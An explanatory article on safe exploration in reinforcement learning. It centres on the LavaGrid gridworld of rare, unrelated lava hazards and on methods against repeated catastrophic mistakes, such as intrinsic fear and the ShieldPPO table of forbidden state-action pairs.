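# Gridworlds with long-tailed rare hazards as a test of safe exploration in reinforcement learning

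## Background: learning by trial when some errors are catastrophic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The program makes mistakes as it learns, and some do far more damage than the lesson is worth. Safe exploration means avoiding or limiting catastrophic mistakes during this learning. Researchers often test methods for it in gridworlds, small environments of square tiles in which the program moves step by step. A few gridworlds contain hazards that are rare, varied and unrelated to one another. The clearest case is LavaGrid, which *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) introduced to test whether a program keeps making the same catastrophic mistake.

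### An agent on a small grid

In a grid of three tiles by three, the agent, which is the program that learns, starts in the bottom left corner. A goal lies in the bottom right corner, and the tile between them holds lava. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the agent's interaction with its environment as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives the environment's current state, which here is just the tile it stands on, and selects an action (up, down, left or right). One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. A move against the outer wall leaves the agent where it was.

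An episode is one complete run, from the starting tile to the goal or the lava, after which the agent goes back to the start. Suppose that every move earns −1, that reaching the goal adds 10 and that entering the lava adds −100. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Going up, right, right and down takes four moves and gives a return of 6, while stepping straight to the right gives −101. Many researchers also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

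G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the four-move route is worth about 3.85.

A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the whole setup is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

This grid is small enough that we can list every possible error. The agent can act on seven tiles, with four actions on each, giving 28 state-action pairs. Exactly two of these, moving right from the starting tile and moving down from the centre, lead into the lava. A catastrophic mistake is a state-action pair with a result so bad that it should not happen again. The definition includes the state because the same action can be safe elsewhere, as moving right is on most of the grid.

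The agent does not know any of this at the start, so it has to explore. If it picks among the four moves at random, with no time limit, it ends in the lava in 15 episodes out of 17, or about 88%. The danger remains after it has found the good route. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally takes a random one. An agent that still moves at random one time in a hundred will enter the lava about once in 200 episodes, because two tiles on its route border the lava and one in four random moves from each tile leads into it.

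Often the agent sees only part of the state. For example, if it could see only the tile in front of it, an agent facing up from the starting tile would see an empty tile and miss the lava at its side. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation rather than the full state, and two states with very different dangers may produce the same observation.

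### Why some errors are too costly to learn from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent must sometimes take actions that do not look best on present information in order to learn about its environment. These actions can be dangerous because the agent understands their consequences poorly. In an Atari video game, the worst outcome is some lost points. Elsewhere, a bad action may trap the agent in a state it cannot leave or destroy it, as when a robot helicopter flies into the ground.

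The usual exploration methods do not account for catastrophic errors. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks some actions at random, and R-max treats unexplored actions optimistically. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated methods could do greater harm, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that makes random moves.

Engineers often deal with the problem by hand. They can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding its policy. On the three-by-three grid, a designer could block the two fatal pairs. As Amodei and colleagues observed, this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

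"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists other remedies, each with a limitation. An agent can practise in simulation, but a simulator can't capture every complex situation. It can experiment freely inside a region that its designers know to be safe, as a quadcopter can when it flies high enough for a person or a backup policy to rescue it. A person can check risky actions before the agent takes them, but not if there are too many or they come too fast. All of these remedies work best when someone already has a rough idea of where the danger is.

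Amodei and colleagues thought that a rough idea of which actions are dangerous would often be enough to explore safely. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. They therefore proposed a suite of toy environments with traps for unwary agents, in which the catastrophes would follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to foresee them. They worried that the catastrophes might be idiosyncratic, so that agents would learn about the particular traps in the suite and nothing about traps in general.

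A hazard is idiosyncratic if an agent can learn nothing from it about any other hazard. Such hazards would be a flaw in the test that Amodei and colleagues had in mind. LavaGrid's designers deliberately included them, and much of the disagreement about what such an environment can measure stems from that choice.

### Why researchers use gridworlds

In a gridworld, a researcher can count catastrophic mistakes exactly. The designer can list every state and, having placed the hazards, knows which state-action pairs are fatal. After a real crash, by contrast, investigators have to work out which of many earlier actions caused it. Gridworld runs are also inexpensive and do no physical damage, so an agent can fail thousands of times, and the researcher can repeat the experiment from different random starting points to see how much luck affected the result.

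Much of this work uses Minigrid, a free software library. In *Minigrid & Miniworld*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) explained that they kept the code simple so that users could understand all of it and adapt it to their needs. In one of their demonstrations, the code that generates the grid took 26 lines. Each tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent has seven actions, including turning and moving forward, and may see only the part of the grid near it. By default, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Shperberg and colleagues built LavaGrid on this library.

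Minigrid's standard reward is a poor guide to danger, though. As the appendix to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets it out, an agent that reaches the goal earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed),

and an agent that runs out of time or enters the lava earns zero. Burning up and wandering about until the episode ends therefore count the same. Anyone who wants to study catastrophes in Minigrid has to change the reward or keep a separate record of harm.

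In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) defended the simplicity of gridworlds, arguing that it makes the learning problem easy and leaves fewer confounding factors. They also saw gridworlds as a minimal safety check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small grid is unlikely to behave safely in a harder setting. Safe behavior on a small grid does not imply safe behavior in a harder setting, however, and Leike and colleagues warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

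### The DeepMind suite

AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of environments from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the main precedent for LavaGrid. Each environment presents one safety problem on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In several of them, reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and each step gives −1 by default. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

Leike and colleagues gave each environment a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and expresses what the designers actually want. In one environment, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The box's position doesn't affect the reward, but the performance function deducts 10 if the box ends in a corner and 5 if it ends beside a continuous wall. Leike and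 colleagues tried two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both earned high rewards without taking account of where the box ended up.

The performance function measures both task success and safety, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Leike and colleagues acknowledged and accepted this. The weighting of the two is a judgement about how much safety is worth, and a different weighting could change the agents' ranking.

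The suite's test of safe exploration is the island navigation environment. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to reach a goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. Besides the usual observation, the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, in steps along the grid, and it should keep that number above zero at all times, including during learning. The hidden performance function is identical to the reward function in this environment, so the relevant measure of safety is the number of times the robot enters the water while learning.

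A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during its million steps of training. Someone who looked only at the finished policies would have called the task solved. We can infer little from this result about how hard safe exploration is for an algorithm designed for it, because neither A2C nor Rainbow had any mechanism for using the distance signal. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) called the suite's failures unsurprising for the same reason in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, a shorter account for general readers.

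In another environment in the suite, the agent learns to cross a gap between two areas of lava, and the gap shifts by one cell in the test. Leike and colleagues reported average returns of −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C in the shifted version. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. The agents had trained on a single layout, so their training did little to encourage behavior that would work in other layouts.

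### Rare hazards and average scores

The water around the island is present in every episode, so an agent meets it early and often. Many real hazards follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few events are common and very many are individually rare but together matter. If each of 1,000 kinds of hazard appears in one episode out of 100,000, an agent may run for a long time without meeting any particular kind, but about 1% of episodes will contain a hazard. If what the agent learns about one kind doesn't carry over to the others, learning to avoid that kind removes only a thousandth of the risk.

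Failures of this sort barely change an average score. If a hazard appears in one episode out of 1,000 and an agent fails every time it does, the agent still succeeds in 99.9% of episodes, but it has 1,000 catastrophes over a million episodes.

The failure is almost as hard to see in the average return. Suppose that, with the rewards from the small grid, the agent earns 6 in an ordinary episode and −101 when the hazard appears. Its average return is 0.999 × 6 + 0.001 × (−101), or about 5.89, while an agent that never failed would earn close to 6. A gap of less than 2% can easily be lost in the variation between training runs.

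Raising the hazard's penalty from −100 to −100,000 makes the failure visible by lowering the average return to about −94, but it also favors inaction. If an episode lasts at most 20 moves, an agent that bumps against the wall the whole time earns −20. This is a standing-still policy, which avoids harm by doing almost nothing and so earns little reward. A learner that cannot tell when the hazard is present, and can choose only between these two policies, does better by standing still.

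Some researchers record harm separately from the reward, in a signal called the cost. Others use a shield, which removes actions it classifies as unsafe before the agent chooses.

They also disagree about what an agent should have to achieve when hazards are rare. Shperberg and colleagues require that it never repeat a catastrophic mistake already made by itself or by another agent sharing its record. Constrained MDPs and conditional value at risk (CVaR) allow some harm but limit its average, either over all cases or over a chosen worst fraction of them. Where even one catastrophe would be too many, the aim has to be to prevent the first mistake, because a record of past mistakes would come too late. The remaining view is that researchers should measure how competently an agent handles rare cases it has never met.

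## LavaGrid: an environment of rare, unrelated hazards

To require that an agent never repeat a catastrophic mistake, a researcher must define which actions are catastrophic and when two mistakes count as the same one. Shperberg and colleagues did this by adding one element to the POMDP. They then built LavaGrid, a minimal environment with the many rare hazards, clear safety criterion and finite set of states they needed.

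### A safety label on states and actions

A POMDP with catastrophic actions, or POMDP-CA, is a POMDP with a safety label L. This is a function that equals 1 if an action is safe in a given state and 0 if it is not. The set of catastrophic pairs is then

C = {(s, a) : L(s, a) = 0}

On the three-by-three grid, L equals 0 for two of the 28 state-action pairs and 1 for the other 26. The label is binary, so it does not distinguish a bad accident from a worse one. It also does not record how often an action does harm, which matters when the same action in the same state is sometimes fatal and sometimes harmless.

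The agent faces a sequence of POMDP-CAs, M₁, M₂ and so on, which may differ in their states, transitions and rewards but all share the same L. A pair that is catastrophic in one environment is therefore catastrophic in any other where it appears, whichever agent encounters it. This shared label makes it possible to identify the same mistake across environments.

When it reaches the k-th environment, the agent looks for a single policy π with the highest total expected return over all the environments so far:

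J(π) = E[G₁] + E[G₂] + … + E[Gₖ]

Here Gᵢ is the discounted return in Mᵢ. The formula has no term for catastrophes because Shperberg and colleagues treat the ban on repeated mistakes as a separate constraint. A first mistake does not violate that constraint, but the reward function may still penalize it.

Each environment in the sequence is drawn from the same long-tailed distribution. The environments are nearly identical except for a few idiosyncratic states and transitions, which represent rare events. In Shperberg and colleagues' example, a self-driving car meets ordinary traffic on most trips, but one day a dog jumps in front of it. The dog in the road is an idiosyncratic state, and driving on is a catastrophic action in that state. The sequence of environments represents the trips of one car or a whole fleet.

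Some events on the road recur fairly often, while others will almost certainly never happen again. As an example of the second kind, Shperberg and colleagues cited a video from the self-driving company Waymo in which a car encounters an elderly woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck. A sequel, *A Rule-Based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022), contrasted hitting the car in front, a danger in many driving scenarios, with hitting a deer that suddenly crosses the road.

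The POMDP-CA is meant for problems in which designers cannot identify every catastrophic pair beforehand. Other test environments assume that they can. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MiniGridSafe, which extends Minigrid with slippery tiles and patrolling adversaries. Their software generates a formal model of each environment and uses it to calculate the risk of every action in every state before training begins. In one environment, for example, the agent slips north or south with a probability of 0.1, and the model includes that probability. An agent in LavaGrid has no such model and finds out that a pair is catastrophic by executing it.

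The agent learns immediately whether an action was safe, because Shperberg and colleagues assume that it receives a safety label along with the reward after each action. They call this a strong assumption. In a chain of states where every available action leads to the next state and the last state is a crash, the catastrophic mistake is the action that entered the chain, perhaps many steps before anything visibly went wrong. They suggest that a simulator run backward, or human accident investigators, could supply the label afterward. LavaGrid avoids this difficulty because the fatal action is the step onto the lava itself, and the agent could still have turned away one move earlier. In the sequel, Shperberg and colleagues dropped the assumption. The agent observes only that a collision has occurred, and a human expert works out which action caused it.

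### The map and the lava

In LavaGrid, the walls, starting tile and goal are the same in every episode, and only the lava changes. At the start of each episode, the program randomly sets each tile to have lava or not, independently of the other tiles.

Each tile has its own fixed probability of lava, and this probability rises exponentially along the best path to the goal. Lava is therefore most likely to appear where a competent agent walks. Spreading the same amount of lava evenly would put more of it on tiles that such an agent never visits, where it would not test the agent.

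The program also gives each lava tile one of three types. Red lava has a probability of 94%, blue lava 5% and purple lava 1%. All three end the episode with the same penalty, so the types only divide each hazard into a common version and two rarer ones. If a tile had lava in 1% of episodes, red lava would appear there about once in 106 episodes, blue lava once in 2,000 and purple lava once in 10,000.

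About 94% of episodes contain no lava. Shperberg and colleagues put the number of possible lava configurations at 2 × 10²⁵, where a configuration specifies the condition of every tile, and they treat each one as a separate POMDP-CA. A tile can have no lava, red lava, blue lava or purple lava, so the total suggests that the map has 42 tiles that can hold lava, since 4⁴² is about 1.9 × 10²⁵.

The total also overstates how varied the environment is in practice. Since the tiles receive lava independently and 94% of episodes have none, at most about 0.2% of episodes can have lava on two or more tiles, and at least 97% of the episodes with lava must have it on exactly one. On a map of 42 tiles, there are only 126 ways to place one lava tile of one of three types. Almost all of the other configurations are too improbable for any experiment to produce. An agent therefore encounters a tail of about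 a hundred hazards with very unequal frequencies, and occasionally two of them together.

Shperberg and colleagues also used a version with three possible goals, one in each corner except the one where the agent starts. With goals in three corners, there is no single best path on which to concentrate the lava, and every tile has a 0.5% probability of lava. If the map again has 42 tiles, about 19% of episodes contain lava, compared with 6% in the one-goal version. But much of that lava lies out of the agent's way, and a route over ten tiles would cross lava in only about 5% of episodes.

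In this version, the goal changes between tasks while the safety labels stay the same. What an agent learns about a lava tile on its way to one corner still applies when it heads for another, so a record of its mistakes can be useful in all three tasks.

### Lava that the agent cannot see

The agent observes the tiles in a 5×5 window in the direction it faces, and the goal's position relative to its own. Minigrid's default window is 7×7, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library. The agent cannot see lava, even on the tile directly ahead, so the size of the window makes little difference to its safety. Instead, the agent receives a code that identifies the current episode's configuration.

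This is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in it. To see how it works, take a map with only two tiles that can hold lava, and only one type of lava. There are four configurations:

| Lava on | Code |
|---|---|
| neither tile | 1 0 0 0 |
| the left tile | 0 1 0 0 |
| the right tile | 0 0 1 0 |
| both tiles | 0 0 0 1 |

The left tile is deadly in two of these configurations, 0100 and 0001. Any two codes in the table differ in exactly two places, so these two are no more alike than any other pair. An agent that has burned on the left tile under 0100 therefore gets no hint from 0001 that the same tile is deadly again, and it will have to make what LavaGrid counts as a new mistake to find out.

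Ordinary Minigrid lava, by contrast, always has the same object number. The library encodes each visible tile as three numbers, which give the kind of object, its color and whether a door is open. In the environment on the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* page, the agent has to pass through a narrow gap in a strip of lava to reach the goal. An agent that learns not to move forward when the tile ahead has lava's number can use the same rule for the whole strip and for lava on other maps.

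Shperberg and colleagues prevented this kind of learning because they wanted lava on different tiles to represent different events. Red lava on one tile might stand for a dog running in front of the car, and red lava on the next tile for a patch of ice. Learning to brake hard for dogs teaches a driver nothing useful about ice, where braking hard can make things worse.

The design also makes an agent's behavior easier to interpret. If an agent in ordinary Minigrid steps into lava once and then avoids it on nine other tiles, it may be keeping a record of its accidents, or it may have learned what lava looks like. LavaGrid rules out the second explanation. If the agent stops making a particular mistake while still walking to the goal, it has most likely learned something about that configuration. Its first mistakes depend largely on which configurations happen to come up, so a researcher can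 judge it by the mistakes it repeats.

One objection to LavaGrid is that real hazards often resemble one another. A driver who has nearly hit a dog will probably be more careful around deer, and an agent that learned to avoid only the exact mistakes it had already made would drive poorly. The sequel by Shperberg and colleagues gives this objection some support. They used a highway simulation in which agents almost never returned to exactly the same state, so a record of exact state-action pairs was useless. A human expert therefore wrote rules that each covered a class of mistakes, such as accelerating when too close to the car in front.

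In five training runs, 28 rules were enough to cover all the agents' mistakes. Most of the rules were added in the first 40,000 steps, and an average of four more were added later for rarer mistakes. So the great majority of collisions in this simulation were of kinds that recurred. But the simulation had only six driving scenarios, all equally likely, so it left less room for strange events than a real road does. The definitions in the sequel also allow for a mistake that has no equivalent. LavaGrid is a reasonable model of such isolated mistakes, although it is a poor model of driving as a whole.

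Even in LavaGrid, the hazards are probably not completely unrelated. Every code except the one for an empty map means there is lava somewhere, and the lava is most likely to be on the best path. In principle, an agent could learn from its accidents to take a detour whenever it receives an unfamiliar code. It would then avoid some first mistakes without knowing where the lava was.

A standard neural network would find this hard to learn. Each entry in the code has its own weights, and training does not adjust the weights of an entry that has always been zero. The network's behavior under a new code will therefore depend mostly on what it learned under familiar ones. In 94% of episodes the map is empty and the best path is safe, so an agent that has learned that path well is likely to walk straight into a new hazard.

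### One code for the rarest configurations

No computer could store a list with 2 × 10²⁵ entries. Shperberg and colleagues therefore used one entry for all configurations with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 50 million), so their agents cannot tell these configurations apart.

For the other configurations in the one-goal version, the agent's observation identifies the state almost completely. The goal never moves, so the agent can tell which tile it is on from the goal's relative position, and which configuration it is in from the code. Under the shared code, however, an agent may be on the same tile with the same observation in two episodes, yet moving forward is safe in one and catastrophic in the other, where lava lies ahead.

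This creates a problem for any record of past mistakes. If the record contains the observation and the action, one accident will block that action in every configuration with the shared code, including those in which it is safe. The agent then generalizes from one hazard to others, which the one-hot code should prevent. If the record contains the true state instead, the agent can't tell whether its present state is in the record, and may repeat the mistake. In the sequel, Shperberg and colleagues treat observations as states. They acknowledge that a safe state and an unsafe one can produce the same observation, but report that the approximation worked well in their driving simulation.

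We can estimate how often the shared code would appear in the three-goal version, because every tile there has the same probability of lava. Assuming 42 tiles and the same cut-off of 2 × 10⁻⁸, about 17,000 configurations would have their own codes. These are the empty map, all 126 configurations with one lava tile, two-thirds of those with two, and all those with three red lava tiles and no others. The shared code would cover the rest and appear in roughly one episode in 3,600.

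At that rate, the shared code has little effect on an agent's average results. It matters more to anyone using LavaGrid to study extremely rare events, since a dog and a patch of ice become indistinguishable once they are rare enough. A longer list of codes would only partly solve this. An event with a probability of one in 50 million will hardly ever happen twice in an experiment, so testing whether an agent repeats a mistake requires moderately rare hazards.

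### The rewards

The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −1000 for stepping onto lava, so one accident cancels the goal rewards of 100 successful episodes. Shperberg and colleagues define the reward for every other step as the agent's L₁ distance from the goal divided by the maximum distance. The L₁ distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the agent and the goal. If the maximum distance on a map is 10, an agent three columns and five rows from the goal would receive 0.8.

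It is unclear whether this term is a reward or a penalty. Shperberg and colleagues write it without a minus sign, which, taken literally, would reward the agent for staying away from the goal. If we ignore discounting, an agent that waited on a tile with a step term of 0.8 would collect more reward in 13 steps than it would get for reaching the goal. With a minus sign, each step carries a penalty that shrinks as the agent approaches the goal, which gives it an incentive to go there.

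The minus sign is more plausible, because some agents in the experiments learned almost never to move and had negative returns. With a positive reward at each step, an agent that stood still would have a positive return unless occasional steps into lava pulled its average below zero. Anyone rebuilding LavaGrid from the written description should settle the sign before comparing agents, because under the literal reading an agent that avoids both the lava and the goal could earn the highest return.

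## The case for counting repeated mistakes

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment will discover some hazards only by running into them. Researchers who count repeated mistakes therefore excuse the first mistake and count only its repeats. Shperberg and colleagues compare the agent to a toddler who touches a hot stove once and never again. Similarly, a fleet of cars becomes steadily safer if no car repeats a mistake that any car in the fleet has already made.

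A first catastrophic mistake is excused only if nobody foresaw it. If designers know that an action is catastrophic, they should remove it before the agent starts. The ban on repeating mistakes does not apply to ordinary errors. An agent learning to drive can usefully try poor cruising speeds and lane positions many times as it improves, but it should not hit the car in front more than once.

Common measures of learning don't capture this difference. Researchers usually check whether the final policy is optimal, how many suboptimal actions the agent took, or how much less reward it collected than the best policy would have. An agent that hit the same wall 20 times in a million steps could still do well on all three.

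### Why neural networks repeat mistakes

An agent that keeps a table of estimates for each state and action still has its estimate for a lava tile long after it stops going there, but a neural network may lose that estimate. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, first released in 2016) traced repeated catastrophes in deep Q-networks to this loss.

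A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, training shifts the estimate toward a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The network trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's recent steps. Early in training, the buffer contains many accidents, and the estimates for dangerous actions fall. Once the agent avoids the danger, ordinary steps gradually replace the accidents in the buffer. Training on those steps can still change the estimates for dangerous actions, because they depend on the same weights, and no new accidents correct the estimates. They can then drift upward until the agent tries the dangerous action again.

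A replay buffer that keeps everything only delays forgetting, because 100 accidents in a million steps make up 0.01% of the samples. A larger penalty doesn't prevent forgetting either, because the penalty is lost when the accident leaves the buffer. Lipton and colleagues illustrated the problem with a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

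They demonstrated the effect in a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. Going past either edge is fatal. The solution is to stay high on the hill and step back whenever the edge is near. A DQN learned this quickly, but with more training it began to move right every time. In Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart back and forth to balance a pole on it, a DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

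### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear. It adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After an accident, the program copies the states within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear model draws half of its training examples from each buffer. Accidents are rare, so the program can keep all of them, and they never become a tiny share of the training examples.

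The program then subtracts a penalty from the DQN's target:

y_fear = y − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker it was 40, so moving into a state with an estimated danger of 0.5 brought a penalty of 20, while the reward for a single turn was at most 1.

This penalty could make an agent too cautious to do its task well. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues proved that if the best policy is in a danger zone with probability at most ε, an agent that learns the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. But with the same λ, once ε exceeds 0.025, the limit is above the highest possible reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is of little help for tasks such as driving in traffic, where good performance requires staying close to danger.

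In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a fear radius of 20 steps instead of 5. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues also trained a DQN more often on its stored catastrophes, without a fear model, but it did no better than an ordinary DQN. The agent apparently also needed a warning while it could still change course.

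They then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN never scored within the time limit, but one with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggested that the agent may have been trading lives for points. A penalty discourages that trade but can't rule it out.

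These experiments counted all catastrophes, whether or not the agent had made the same mistake before. In Adventure Seeker, the player almost never stands at exactly the same position twice, so two falls off the right edge are the same mistake only in a loose sense. Counting repeats therefore requires deciding how similar two mistakes must be to count as the same one.

### Fear learned from others

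Intrinsic fear requires the agent to have accidents of its own. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) used a few demonstrations instead. They recorded 38 three-action sequences in which an agent approached a fatal state and 38 in which it did not. A network with an external memory compared the learning agent's recent observations with these examples and gave the agent a negative reward when their similarity to the dangerous examples passed a threshold.

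They tested this in Sidewalk, an environment from Miniworld, the three-dimensional companion to Minigrid. Death in Sidewalk ends the episode without a penalty, so the reward alone doesn't directly show the agent what to avoid. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy while limiting how much each update changes it. With PPO alone, episodes averaged 115 steps out of a maximum of 150. Adding fear with a threshold of 0.60 raised the average to 135 steps, while a threshold of 0.95, which penalized only close matches, lowered it to 108.

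The agents lived longer at the lower thresholds, but they hardly ever reached the goal. Their average reward from the environment was 0.001 or less at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that used a predefined optimal policy. Sanchez and colleagues attributed this partly to PPO's weak exploration. Even so, an agent that survives without reaching the goal behaves much like one that stands still.

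In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier method to desirable behavior as well as danger, and again reported longer episodes in Sidewalk. They kept the learned signal weaker than the environment's reward so that experience can eventually outweigh a mistaken warning, though a strong enough reward can also outweigh a correct one.

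### A table of catastrophic pairs

Shperberg and colleagues' algorithm, ShieldPPO, forbids recorded mistakes outright. It runs PPO as usual and adds a table of every state-action pair that has proved catastrophic. The shield S(s, a) equals 0 if the pair is in the table and 1 if it is not. Before the agent acts, the program multiplies the policy's probabilities by these values and rescales them to add up to 1:

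π′(a | s) = π(a | s) × S(s, a) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of π(a | s) × S(s, a) over all the actions available in s.

In the three-by-three grid, moving right from the starting tile leads into lava. Suppose the policy's probabilities there are 0.6 for right, 0.2 for up, and 0.1 each for down and left. After the agent has burned once, the program sets the probability of moving right to 0. The other three add up to 0.4, so dividing each by 0.4 makes them 0.5 for up and 0.25 each for down and left, in the same proportions as before.

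The agent chooses a recorded pair with a probability of exactly zero, whatever the network later learns or forgets and however large the reward. Each pair can enter the table only once, so the agent can burn at most twice on this grid, once for each fatal pair, no matter how long it trains. If ten agents act one at a time and share a table that updates immediately, they can burn at most twice in total, compared with up to 20 times if each keeps its own table.

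This guarantee requires a correct table, an agent that can recognize its state, and at least one unblocked action. When the table forbids every action in a state, the program switches to a default policy, which may have to repeat a mistake. In their follow-up paper, Shperberg and colleagues used a default policy that picked among the unsafe actions at random. LavaGrid doesn't have this problem, because an agent facing lava can always turn.

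The table is also easy to reuse with many learning algorithms and for new goals, and engineers can check a new policy against it before release. A penalty, by contrast, mixes what the agent learns about danger with what it learns about its current task. In the sequel, a version of PPO with a large artificial penalty for collisions did worse than most of the other methods, and in some driving tasks it did worse than ordinary PPO.

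### Saving space and covering similar mistakes

A table grows with every new mistake and takes longer to search. Shperberg and colleagues suggest saving space by deleting the entries that agents encounter least often, since a better policy will never come near many of the early mistakes. This is risky with long-tailed hazards, because the entry for a hazard that appears once in 10,000 episodes is also rarely used, and deleting it would let the agent make the same mistake again.

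They also suggest a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that stores a row of bits, all 0 at first. To record a pair, the program uses several hash functions to convert it into positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a pair later, it looks at the same positions. If any bit is 0, the program never recorded the pair. If all the bits are 1, it probably did, although other pairs may have set them.

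A Bloom filter blocks every recorded mistake, but it also blocks some safe actions. With ten bits for each recorded pair and seven hash functions, it would wrongly block about 0.8% of safe pairs. A route of ten safe moves would then have about an 8% chance of including at least one blocked move, which the agent would have to find a way around.

Tables and Bloom filters do not help with mistakes that are only similar to a recorded one. A learned shield can help with these, using a classifier trained on safe and catastrophic pairs to estimate whether a new pair is safe. Its size stays constant, and it can block a dangerous action that no agent has tried, but it can also block safe actions or let a known mistake through. A hybrid shield blocks any action that is in the table or that the classifier labels unsafe. This restores the guarantee against repeated mistakes, although the shield may still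 block some safe actions.

In LavaGrid, Shperberg and colleagues tested only the table. They first tested the learned shield in the sequel, using the highway simulation. A table of exact pairs did not help there, but ShieldPPO with a learned shield had higher returns and fewer collisions than PPO in most of the driving tasks. Safety rules written by an expert worked even better than the learned shield. Because safe actions greatly outnumbered unsafe ones, Shperberg and colleagues trained the shield on equal numbers of examples from two buffers, as Lipton and colleagues had done for the fear model.

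### The LavaGrid experiments

In LavaGrid, Shperberg and colleagues compared ShieldPPO with ordinary PPO and three safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Two of these, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, are designed to keep the expected cost below a limit. The third, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), focuses on the worst outcomes, and the researchers tested it with a more cautious CVaR setting of 0.25 and a less cautious one of 0.75. They averaged each result over five runs.

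With one agent and one goal, the algorithms learned very different policies:

| Algorithm | Policy it learned | Repeated a mistake in the first 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldPPO | Optimal | No |
| CPO | Good, but not optimal | Yes |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Poor, with a negative return | Yes |
| PPO | Usually standing still, optimal in some runs | Yes |
| WCSAC, both settings | Almost never moving | Yes |

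ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, and its mistake rate fell over time. Only WCSAC made fewer mistakes per step, and it did so by hardly moving. A researcher who counted every catastrophe would rank WCSAC safest, but one who counted only repeats would choose ShieldPPO.

PPO also learned to stand still, although it isn't designed for safety. Shperberg and colleagues conjectured that it kept repeating the same heavily penalized mistakes until moving no longer seemed worthwhile. The rewards make this plausible. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal and −1000 for stepping onto lava, so if we ignore the small reward for each step, walking has a positive expected return only when the risk of lava is below about 1%. An agent that always took the best path and ignored the codes would step onto lava in up to 6% of episodes, for an average return as low as −51.

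ShieldPPO can get below that 1% quickly. Red lava makes up 94% of all lava. Once the table covers the red lava along the agent's route, less than 0.4% of episodes contain a hazard the agent has not met. If the agent can then walk around the known hazards, its average return is at least 6.

In the second experiment, ten agents learned at the same time, each in its own sequence of environments. The agents with a shared table reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than those with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. Without a shield, the agents did not even learn a good policy. We would expect roughly this speedup if filling the table takes up most of the learning time, since ten agents together encounter hazards ten times as fast as one.

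The gain in speed depends on the task. In the highway simulation, ten cars that shared a set of safety rules had almost ten times fewer collisions than ten cars that each had their own set, but they did not learn good policies noticeably faster. Shperberg and colleagues explained that learning to drive took much longer than learning to avoid most collisions.

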